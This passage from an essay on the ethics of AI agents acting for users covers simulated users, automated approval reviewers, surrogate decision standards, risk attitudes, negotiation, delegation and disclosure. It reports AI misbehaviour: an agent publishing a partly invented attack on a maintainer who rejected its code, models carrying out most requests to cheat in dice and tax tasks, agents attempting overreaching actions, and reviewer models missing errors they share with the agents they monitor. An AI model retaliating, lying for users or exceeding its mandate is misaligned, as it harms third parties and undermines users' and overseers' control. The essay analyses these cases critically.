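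Simulators also represent some people worse than others. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 shopping tasks with an AI agent. For participants in the United States, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real ones by an average of 15.1 percentage points across levels of difficulty. The difference was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

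Some of this error may come from the method. The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each, so a task the agent failed all five times would probably go better on later attempts with any user. This can't easily explain the difference between dialects, because both groups drew on the same tasks. Changing only the model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate on the full set of 115 shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

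*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when developers evaluate AI assistants. This is compatible with the other results. A developer comparing two agents needs a reasonably typical user and can check the result with a smaller group of people, whereas a model answering for the traveller has to predict what she in particular would say.

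*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that personal information made a language model only modestly more accurate at predicting individual people's answers. It tested models of specific people, each based on that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people's own.

A model that approves actions for users can have a low average error and still fail those whose preferences are unusual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality questionnaires and found that models often stay close to what is typical of the population. If 80% of travellers would accept a cheaper morning flight, a proxy that always accepts will be right 80% of the time but wrong for every traveller who would have refused.

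Predictions are more accurate for narrow decisions that people make repeatedly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in hypothetical situations. Their system predicted the answers with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9%. They also found that people often shared too much or too little. A system that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

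In the trip example, a proxy is useful mainly if it has information that the agent lacks. Suppose each booking costs $300 and there is an 80% chance that the user means the first. Booking the first without asking her has an expected loss of $60, which her own answer would avoid. If a proxy with the same emails as the agent answers "the first", the expected loss is still $60, but an agent that mistakes this for her own answer will treat the matter as settled. An agent should therefore label a simulated answer as a guess and not count it as the user's consent.

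### Better protection, less authority

The ethical case for automated approval rests mainly on how badly manual approval works. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Many users had already turned off most approval prompts, so a reviewer gives them more protection without removing a choice they were still making. The tradeoff is worse for people who read every prompt carefully, and in March Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for them.

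Having a model refer suspicious actions to the user doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of model and user. In Yan's experiment, the model reviewer couldn't block anything itself, so it referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A reviewer with the power to block would have stopped all seven, but that would have meant overruling people about their own errand. For example, 84% of those participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed.

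When a model reviews an agent's actions, the company that sells the agent decides much of what counts as harm and consent. Anthropic lets users add rules and exceptions, but its instructions for interpreting a user's permission are the same for everyone. Anthropic also has an interest in longer runs with few interruptions, and it advertises in its announcement that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. It might therefore tolerate more missed harm than its users would.

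In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, including Codex and the Claude chatbot but not Claude Code. They found that users of the commercial products often have to choose between frequent permission prompts and model reviewers that offer little transparency or control.

Anthropic lets users print its default rules, OpenAI publishes its policy, and users of either product can go back to manual approval. These measures preserve a good deal of authority for a programmer, but much less for someone who uses a Claude app to plan a trip and will never open a settings file. That person needs a few choices in plain language, such as "always ask me before cancelling a booking", and an independent measurement of how often the reviewing model misses harm.

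### Whether a default counts as consent

Vonk (2026) had chosen to use auto mode before August, but objected in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Claude Code shows new users a notice of the change when the default first applies to them, but the notice doesn't ask them to agree. Someone who misses it has hardly consented to having a model approve actions for them.

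Manual mode was also a default that users hadn't chosen. Every product has to start in some mode, and a company can reasonably choose the one that best protects typical users, provided they can easily switch out of it. This justifies the default on safety grounds, but it doesn't mean that users who leave the setting unchanged have consented to it.

A better comparison is hiring an accountant. The client doesn't approve each entry, but she knows that she has delegated the work, roughly what it covers and how to end the arrangement. Anthropic could come closer to this by asking each new user to choose a mode. Many would click through that question too, but they would have to answer it only once, and Anthropic could explain the decision in terms they understand.

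A user who consents to ordinary delegation hasn't consented to everything the agent might do. She may be happy to let a model approve fare searches but still expect to decide on a $300 cancellation herself.

### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

A reviewer model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose the agent gets 1% of cancellations wrong, the reviewer misses 11% of those mistakes, and each missed mistake loses a $300 ticket. The average loss is about $0.33 per trip. If half of the agent's mistakes come from ambiguous wording that the reviewer misreads in the same way, the reviewer misses all of those and 11% of the rest, and the average loss rises to about $1.67.

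This concern is realistic when both models come from the same family, as they do in Claude Code and Codex. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to check the work of other Claude models, warns that language models can favour outputs like their own. Anthropic's experiment with testers couldn't measure this problem because someone had inserted the dangerous commands, so they weren't Claude's own mistakes. The 52 overreaching actions are a better test because Claude attempted them itself. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so mistakes that looked right to everyone are missing.

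Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewing model prevents some shared errors, because those explanations can pass on the agent's misunderstandings. It doesn't help if both models misread the user's original request. Using a model from another company as the reviewer might lead to different mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still share some.

The user can supply information that neither model has about what she meant. Both companies advise users not to rely on the reviewer alone, and Anthropic lets users require an approval prompt for particular actions even in auto mode. If she required one for cancellations, the trip agent could search and compare fares under the model's review, and she would get a single prompt, about cancelling the $300 ticket.

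## Acting on the user's wishes and interests

A user proxy will eventually face a question that its instructions don't settle. Suppose the traveller tells the agent to buy any suitable flight under $400, then boards a long flight without internet access. The seat she needs costs $300 with no refund, or $380 with a full refund if she cancels. She never mentioned refunds. The agent could follow her words literally, predict which ticket she would choose, or work out which one is better for her.

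A user's words are a good guide only to the things she had in mind when she gave the instruction. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. She didn't put all her preferences into words, which nobody can do, so the agent fails her even though it has no aims of its own.

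### Substituted judgement and best interests

Doctors have the same problem when a patient can't make decisions. Under the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics, doctors should help a surrogate, often a relative, try to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgement. The surrogate considers any recorded preferences, the patient's views about how to live, and their attitudes towards sickness, suffering and particular procedures. If nobody knows the patient's values or can reasonably infer them, the surrogate applies the best interests standard instead, weighing the pain a treatment would cause, its likely benefit, any resulting impairment and the patient's quality of life.

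According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, substituted judgement rests on respect for the patient's autonomy, while the best-interests standard rests on beneficence, the duty to do people good. The orthodox view puts the patient's own instructions first, then substituted judgement, then best interests. An agent could follow the same order. If the traveller's mailbox shows that she paid extra for a refundable ticket on five of her last six trips, substituted judgement favours the $380 fare. If the agent has no such record, it has to consider what would be good for a reasonable traveller in her position.

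*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgement combines a prediction of what the person would have decided with a moral claim that the surrogate ought to do the same. An agent might correctly predict that a traveller would book a 6 a.m. flight, as she always does, and also have good evidence that she always regrets it.

Even close relatives are poor at predicting what a patient would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates picked by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate.

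Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On a set of easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. An AI travel agent given only information about what most travellers want might similarly do as well as one that has read all of the user's email.

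Some critics object that predicting a patient's preferences from other people's doesn't respect the patient's autonomy, because it ignores the patient's own reasons. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends an alternative, a language model trained further on one patient's data to serve as a "digital psychological twin". This would answer the objection if the twin were accurate, but models of individual people have so far predicted those people's answers only weakly. Users may also not notice when a model predicts poorly. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), in which people helped develop agents to represent their preferences about energy, warns that taking part may lead people to trust such an agent too much.

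Unlike an unconscious patient, the traveller can answer a question when she lands, and she could have answered one before she left. For an agent, substituted judgement is therefore second best to asking, and is suitable when the user can't be reached or the decision is too small to be worth a question.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether to follow a person's earlier or present wishes once she has lost the competence to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who writes that she would not want her life prolonged if she developed dementia. She later develops it, loses that wish and still enjoys gardening and music. The dispute doesn't arise for a user who can still answer for herself. If a traveller said in January that she always wanted the cheapest fare, and in June that she would pay for flexibility, the later wish should prevail because she is just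 as competent in June. But a proxy that has learned from ten years of her bookings will tend to follow her earlier preference unless it gives much more weight to recent evidence.

### The fixed fare or the refundable one

Even if the agent knows exactly how much the trip is worth to the user, it may not know which ticket she would want, because that also depends on her attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with Nate and Kate, who both much prefer a fashionable restaurant to a mediocre one. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of one at the other, but only Nate is willing to take the chance.

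Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two ways to design an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer fixes or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk, and the user chooses from a menu of tools after seeing how each has performed.

Agents built to the two designs can buy different tickets. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the traveller will have to cancel. The fixed fare costs her $300 whether or not she travels. The refundable fare costs $380 if she travels and nothing if she cancels, which averages $323. The fixed fare is $23 cheaper on average, and it stays cheaper as long as the chance of cancelling is below 80/380, or about 21%.

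However, the fixed fare has the worse bad outcome, in which she loses $300 and has no trip. A cautious person may pay to avoid that. One theory that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, represents caution by giving the better outcome less weight than its probability. Let V be the value of the trip to the traveller in dollars, and w the weight she gives to the outcome in which she travels. The value of each ticket is the value of its worst outcome plus w times the improvement if she travels:

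Fixed fare: −300 + wV

Refundable fare: 0 + w(V − 380)

The fixed fare is better when 380w is greater than 300, which means w is above about 0.79. The trip's value doesn't affect the choice, as long as it is more than $380. A risk-neutral traveller weights travelling by its actual probability, 0.85, and should buy the fixed fare. A cautious traveller might square the probability, which gives a weight of 0.72, and should buy the refundable fare. Both agree on what the trip is worth and how likely they are to cancel.

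A proxy agent that copies the cautious traveller therefore pays the extra $80. A tool designed to minimise average cost buys her the fixed fare instead, and its developer should tell her this beforehand.

### Copying the user's caution or disclosing the tool's

The case for a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and wins. If she is cautious only to make sure she has enough money, the bet has not harmed her. But if she also values not having such risks taken with her savings, the adviser has deprived her of something even though she is richer. Similarly, a traveller who uses her fixed-fare ticket saves $80 but has carried a risk she would have paid to avoid. People may find it alienating when someone acting for them takes risks they wouldn't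 take themselves.

A proxy is also a better choice when the agent speaks for its user. An assistant that emails bold promises in a cautious person's name misrepresents her, even if the promises turn out well.

But some attitudes to risk are unreasonable. A self-driving car shouldn't exceed the speed limit by 30 miles per hour because its passenger hates being late. Caution can also work against the user's own long-term aims. Most people would refuse a single coin toss that wins them $1,000 or loses them $750, but many would accept a hundred such tosses, because good and bad luck would largely even out. Similarly, someone who makes 40 trips like this one a year and always buys a refundable ticket pays an average of $920 a year for protection against losses she could easily absorb.

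An off-the-shelf tool is also easier to test. Its developer can publish how often users miss flights, how long they wait in airports and how much they spend. Clatterbuck and colleagues take American retirement plans as a model. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Even an inexperienced saver can understand that choice. A developer can't publish comparable figures for a proxy that behaves differently for each user. The two approaches also divide responsibility differently between user and developer.

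Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards off-the-shelf tools, though they consider copying the user most plausible for agents that represent people. The trip agent is both a tool and a representative, so it makes more sense to apply the distinction to each action than to the whole agent. The developer could give it a fixed, disclosed rule for fares, and have it be as cautious as the user would be when it tells the organiser whether she will arrive in time.

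### Learning how much risk a user accepts

Economists often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between pairs of lotteries. In a well-known set of ten pairs, the safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth pair, and a cautious person switches later.

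An agent could ask its user similar questions, but her answers would predict her behaviour poorly. People are more cautious with real money than they expect to be when a choice is hypothetical. Different tests also rank the same people differently, so someone who looks cautious on one may look bold on another. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore advise against relying on these tests and warn that a model fitted closely to such noisy answers will predict badly.

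They have more confidence in a simple question about how willing a person is to take risks, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general willingness and predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. But a single underlying trait explained only about 60% of the variation between areas of life such as driving, health and money, so someone who risks missing a flight may still be very careful with a pension.

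Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting by sorting users into broad groups based on their answers. If a traveller answers 0 or 1, her agent would plan for her to reach the airport six hours before an international flight. It would plan for three hours if she answers from 4 to 6, and one hour if she answers 9 or 10. The agent would then adjust to her feedback about travel, but it would not apply what it learned to her investments.

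To choose the fare, the agent needs even less information, only whether the traveller's weight is above or below 0.79. It could have asked her before she boarded, "Would you pay $80 more to get your money back if you cancel?" This question presents the real choice she faces, so it avoids most of the problems with lotteries.

If the agent doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, Buchak says it should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. She compares this to a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but not to repair them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle treats losses as more important than missed gains, which already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

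A better argument for buying the refundable ticket while the traveller is out of reach is that she can undo the purchase. If she would have preferred the fixed fare, she can cancel when she lands and buy it then, although the price may have risen. She would be stuck with a fixed-fare ticket even if she didn't want it. This argument applies to a bold traveller as well as a cautious one.

### When the provider gains from steering the user

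An agent that can predict exactly what its user wants may still not act on it. Wheeler and colleagues point out that a competent agent might serve the commercial goals of the company that provides it. A similar problem can arise when a surrogate makes medical decisions for a patient. Under the AMA Code of Medical Ethics, doctors should consult an ethics committee or similar body if they judge that a surrogate's decision primarily serves the surrogate or another third party. When an agent books a flight, nobody is responsible for checking whose interests the booking serves.

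Companies that deploy agents usually add a system prompt, standing instructions that generally take priority over what the user types. The legal duty of loyalty requires an agent to put the interests of the person it acts for first. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a company may breach this duty if it gives its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. The secrecy matters. An airline's own assistant, for example, can properly offer only that airline's flights, because its users know whose assistant it is.

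An agent's disloyalty is hard for its user to see. Suppose two equally convenient flights cost $300 and $312, and the more expensive one earns the agent's provider a $10 commission. If the agent books that one, the traveller gets a good ticket within her spending limit and sees no reason to complain. Over a million such bookings, users would lose $12 million.

*AI Agents and the Law* also describes a hypothetical agent with a non-commercial motive, which picks a seller committed to ending animal cruelty because training gave the agent that value. Many users would approve, but they hadn't asked the agent to choose a seller on that basis.

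An auditor could test for steering by submitting the same thousand requests with and without the commission and comparing the agent's choices. This would detect a bias of a few dollars that no individual traveller could notice. Asking users whether they are satisfied would reveal neither kind of steering.

### Agents that bargain for people

A loyal agent can also cost its user money by negotiating badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone.

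Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods based on only one run, an all-Opus one in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
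|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Rated fairness of deals (4 is balanced) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The price differences are large for a market in which the median item cost $12. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice a disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

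Competition may not weed out bad agents, because users may not notice when an agent serves them poorly. A seller whose agent gets $38 for an old bicycle may be content because she never sees the $65 deal a better agent might have made. A provider could therefore move its customers to a cheaper model and receive few complaints.

Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't help much either. It had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for. With so few participants, a small effect could have gone undetected.

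One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic remarked on how accurately the agent had modelled his taste. The purchase still failed as substituted judgement, because he didn't need a second snowboard and would probably not have bought one himself.

Project Deal's participants were volunteers who worked for the company, and the market was friendly, so the results may not apply to dealings with strangers or firms. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from simulated consumer markets, where results differed by both model size and model family. It warns that better deals for people with more powerful models could reinforce economic inequality. Supervision might also change the results, since Project Deal's agents worked unattended and *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence affects how an agent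 negotiates.

An agent's ability to refuse may matter more than its ability to persuade. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), fifteen agents played a game in which one asked for money and the other held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. Every asker faced every holder, so the researchers could separate the two sides' effects. After they removed the agents most likely to exaggerate the difference, the holder accounted for 22% of the variation in how much money changed hands and the asker for 4%. A traveller who gives an agent a budget should therefore pay attention to how well it resists a sales pitch. The game is a harsher test than most markets, though, because the holder gained nothing by agreeing.

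### When the user wants something wrong

An agent's loyalty to its user has moral limits, because users sometimes want their agents to cheat. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether delegating makes people more willing to cheat. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. In the second, which had 801 participants, those with a program could choose whether to use it. The two studies had very similar results.

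| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of asking a program to cheat. To cheat with a rule, a person has to write that a two should become a six, whereas with the dial they can ask for profit and leave the method to the program.

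The 15% figure probably overstates the effect. People who used the dial counted as honest only if they chose the most accurate of its seven settings, so a random choice would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle setting without thinking of it as a lie. The drop from 95% to 75% is more persuasive, because those participants could not have written a false rule by accident.

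In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. A fourth study used a task in which people reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross. Participants intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

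The human and AI agents differed much more. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% in the dice game and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message was the most effective remedy. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective in the dice game, where three of the four models still usually cheated. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding about how people phrase their requests is more likely to remain true.

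Delegation doesn't make people behave worse in every way. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who faced a language model's decision were about as considerate when someone had chosen to delegate it (0.53 on an index) as when the model had taken over at random (0.55). But the experiment measured how people treat a model, not what they ask one to do for them.

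Suppose the airline will refund the traveller's old $300 ticket only if she was ill, and she wasn't. She could easily tell the trip agent to say she was, but that would plainly be her own lie. If she instead types "get my money back however you can", the agent may invent the illness, and she never has to think of herself as having lied.

Neither medical standard would stop the agent from lying to the airline. Under substituted judgement, the agent should lie if she would have lied herself, and a standard based on her interests favours the lie because it would get her an extra $300. The limit has to come from a separate principle, that an agent acting for someone should have no more moral licence than that person has. The agent therefore may not lie for her if she may not do so herself.

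Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people easily claim they don't know how a machine will interpret their instructions. The trip agent could follow this advice by replying, "The airline gives refunds only for illness. Were you ill?" She could still lie, but she would have to tell the agent she was ill.

### Choices people want to make themselves

Even an honest agent that predicts its user perfectly might deprive her of tasks she values doing herself. Wheeler and colleagues introduce their survey with an invented user, Maya, who approves a rebooked flight with a tap but hesitates when the agent offers to turn notes from her therapy journal into a full entry. The agent might write the entry well, but Maya was supposed to write it herself. Their respondents also wanted less automation where they feared losing fulfilment. In Köbis and colleagues' later studies, 74% of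 participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, even though the tasks were dull.

People also discover what they want by choosing. A traveller who has to decide between a cheap flight and an old friend's birthday dinner may realise how much the friendship matters to her. If a proxy always decides for her, she loses these chances to learn what she wants. The proxy also loses its best evidence about her, so it will keep acting on the preferences she had when she last chose for herself.

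One reply is that delegating is itself a choice. Medical ethics has a version of this idea called precedent autonomy, in which a surrogate carries out a decision the patient made earlier, anticipating the circumstances. If the traveller says, "Take the cheaper flight even if I miss the dinner", she has decided about the dinner, and the agent respects her autonomy by doing as she says. Making her decide again for her own good would be paternalistic and would conflict with Anthropic's stated aim that Claude treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

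A user's choice to delegate justifies much less of what an agent does when the instruction is vague. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out my trip" hasn't agreed to miss a dinner that she forgot to mention. Even a freely made choice can involve a loss. A man who has a model write his wedding speech wrongs nobody, but he gives up the chance to find out what he would have said.

A developer can let people make that trade. The agent can handle the fares and seats on its own, and ask her whether saving $80 is worth missing the dinner it finds in her calendar.

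## Duties to the people a user proxy deals with

The trip agent emails the conference organiser to say that the traveller will arrive on Tuesday evening and miss the opening session. The organiser, who never agreed to deal with a machine, has to read the message, decide whether to rely on it and perhaps move the traveller's talk.

An agent that never lies can still treat the organiser badly. It can hide that software wrote the message, or imitate personal attention that the traveller never gave. It can take up the organiser's time to save the traveller's, and leave the organiser with nobody to contact if something goes wrong. The traveller has a duty to avoid each of these, but she can do so only if the developer has built the agent to allow it.

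### Disclosing the agent and its user

If the organiser knows that software wrote the email, they can double-check details that a traveller would rarely get wrong about her own trip, such as the day she arrives. If they also know whom the agent works for, they know who has made the commitment. In two recent disputes, the recipients knew only one of these two facts.

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new code. The agent then researched him and published a blog post, with some invented details, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, as Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with software because the account was identified as an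 agent running on OpenClaw, but he couldn't find out whose it was.

Amazon had the opposite problem with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. The assistant works inside a customer's Amazon account, so Amazon could see which customer was buying but not that an agent was doing it. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity decided not to send a signal that would have revealed the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon had already told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store.

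The main objection to disclosure is privacy. A traveller may use an agent because she has a disability or finds it hard to write in English, and she may not want the organiser to wonder why she uses one. She may also fear that people will ignore messages from software.

She can disclose the agent without giving her reasons for using it. A line such as "I am an AI agent writing for Dr Lee" reveals nothing about her health, especially if every agent includes one by default. If only some users had to add it, people might guess why. The organiser may ignore a message from an agent, but hiding the agent denies them the chance to decide how far to trust it.

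Privacy is a better reason for withholding the user's name. Someone asking a clinic about its prices doesn't have to give her name, and her agent shouldn't have to give it either. But once an agent makes a commitment or accuses somebody, it should be possible to trace the user. The agent's provider could keep the name on file and release it only in a dispute.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, unlike the Act's postponed rules on human oversight. Providers must design AI systems, including agents, so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must be clear, accessible and present from the start of the first interaction. Providers can omit it only if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably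 well-informed and observant person, which it wouldn't be in an email with the traveller's signature. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The rule can cover an agent that writes for a private user, but the duty falls on the provider. Someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes has no duty under Article 50. Speaking at a conference may count as professional, but this makes little difference to the email, because the duties for professional users concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest.

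The provider's duty applies only if the system meets four conditions. It must count as AI, which excludes simple rule-based replies, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out. It must also be designed for a genuine two-way exchange, communicate directly instead of through a human intermediary, and be dealing with a person. The table shows how these conditions would probably apply to the trip.

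| What happens | Must the provider build in a notice? |
|---|---|
| The agent emails the organiser and answers their replies | Probably |
| The agent can send only automatic notices and can't handle replies | Probably not, because there is no two-way exchange |
| The traveller copies the agent's draft into an email and sends it herself | Probably not, because she is the intermediary |
| The agent sends the email after she approves the wording | Unclear |
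| The agent deals only with the airline's booking software | No |

The unclear case matters because asking the user to approve the exact wording is otherwise a sensible safeguard. If clicking "approve" made her a human intermediary, the organiser would lose the right to a notice even when she hadn't read the email. Article 50 has a stricter standard for published text on matters of public interest, which needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, and a spell-check isn't enough. The same standard would make sense for emails, although the exception for published text belongs to a different part of the Article.

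Generated text must also carry a mark that software can detect, and since 2 December this has applied to older systems too. But an organiser who only reads the email won't see the mark. RealityTest, a benchmark published in June 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines whether an agent tells the truth when someone asks. Answering truthfully isn't enough either, because an organiser who receives an email that looks like the traveller's own has no reason to ask.

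Article 50 doesn't require an agent to disclose whom it works for. An agent like MJ Rathbun could comply and still leave the person it attacked with no idea who was running it.

### When people expect personal attention

People don't much mind if software reports an arrival time. An apology is different, because part of its value is that somebody has thought about the harm they caused. Suppose a traveller's late change forces the organiser to rearrange a session, and the agent writes in the traveller's name, "I've been thinking about all the work you put into this." If she hasn't, the organiser will credit her with consideration she never showed. The agent should leave that message to her, or say that it is passing on an apology she asked it to make.

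People who give personal attention can also expect it in return. Willison (2026) noted that the task MJ Rathbun chose was labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh explains that the maintainers had reserved it for new programmers. He wanted a beginner to learn from the task and perhaps stay with the project, so he spent longer describing and testing the improvement than it would have taken him to make it, and that effort was wasted on an agent.

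In its blog post, the agent argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. That is reasonable when a project simply needs working code, but here the main purpose was to teach someone. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding anyway.

A ban on agents in personal correspondence could exclude some disabled people. Someone who can't type, or who finds it exhausting to put a message into words, may depend on software to keep in touch with friends. People have also long relied on secretaries and greeting cards for help with what to say.

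The duty should therefore depend on the user's attention to the message, not on who types it. A man with a motor impairment might tell his agent what he wants to say to a bereaved friend, listen to the draft and change a line. He has given the message the attention his friend will assume it received, so he doesn't need to label it as written by an agent. A user who tells an agent to "deal with the condolences this month" hasn't given the messages that attention, whether or not he is disabled.

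This test is harder on someone who is too ill to do even that much. He can let his agent write openly on his behalf, as a relative might, but he gives up some privacy that healthier people keep. He loses less of it if the notice doesn't mention his illness, but he still loses some.

### Shifting work to other people

An agent lets its user send a message with very little effort, but a person still needs as much time to answer it. Suppose the trip agent asks 30 hotels for a conference discount, and each reply takes a receptionist six minutes. The replies take three hours in total, which costs the hotels $90 if staff time costs $30 an hour, and the traveller saves $25. If she had written the emails herself, she would probably have stopped after three, which would have cost the hotels $9.

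Open-source maintainers have this problem with code. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, but volunteers review the changes, and Shambaugh reports a surge in low-quality contributions from people using coding agents. To limit the reviewing, the project requires that a human be involved and be able to show that they understand the change. Refusing the agent's request then created more work. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, and checking and correcting a false accusation takes much longer than generating one.

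Amazon also complained that traffic from AI agents adds costs because it has to filter out fraudulent ad views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. The appeals court that considered the case in August was not persuaded that the harms Amazon described justified blocking the assistant.

Users could reply that companies have shifted work to customers for years, through long waits on hold and chatbots that can't solve the problem, and that an agent that waits on hold for its user only offsets this. This is a good reply when the other party is a large company. A shopper has no duty to look at a shop's advertisements, and a hotel that invites enquiries has accepted the work of answering a normal number of them.

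That argument is weak when the recipient is a volunteer or a stranger, who has shifted no work to anyone. It also doesn't justify sending a hotel questions that its website already answers. A developer can reduce the burden by making the agent check public information first, limiting how many people it contacts and having it obey posted rules such as matplotlib's. The agent should also count other people's time when it works out whether a question is worth asking. On the figures above, the 30 emails take more than three times as much of the hotels' time as they save the traveller.

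### A way to reach a person

The organiser might reply, "Could she speak at nine on Wednesday instead?" The agent may not have the answer, and if it guesses, the programme could go to print with the wrong time. The organiser needs a way to reach someone with the authority to decide. This is even more important when the agent has caused the problem.

Shambaugh publicly asked whoever had deployed MJ Rathbun to contact him. The agent posted an apology, but the post attacking him stayed online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after it published the post, and eventually came forward anonymously. They said that when the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They also said they had neither told it to attack Shambaugh nor read the post before it appeared.

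Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an agent. Which of these happened affects how much blame the operator deserves, but in all three cases, Shambaugh had no way to reach the person who could take the post down. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, became inactive.

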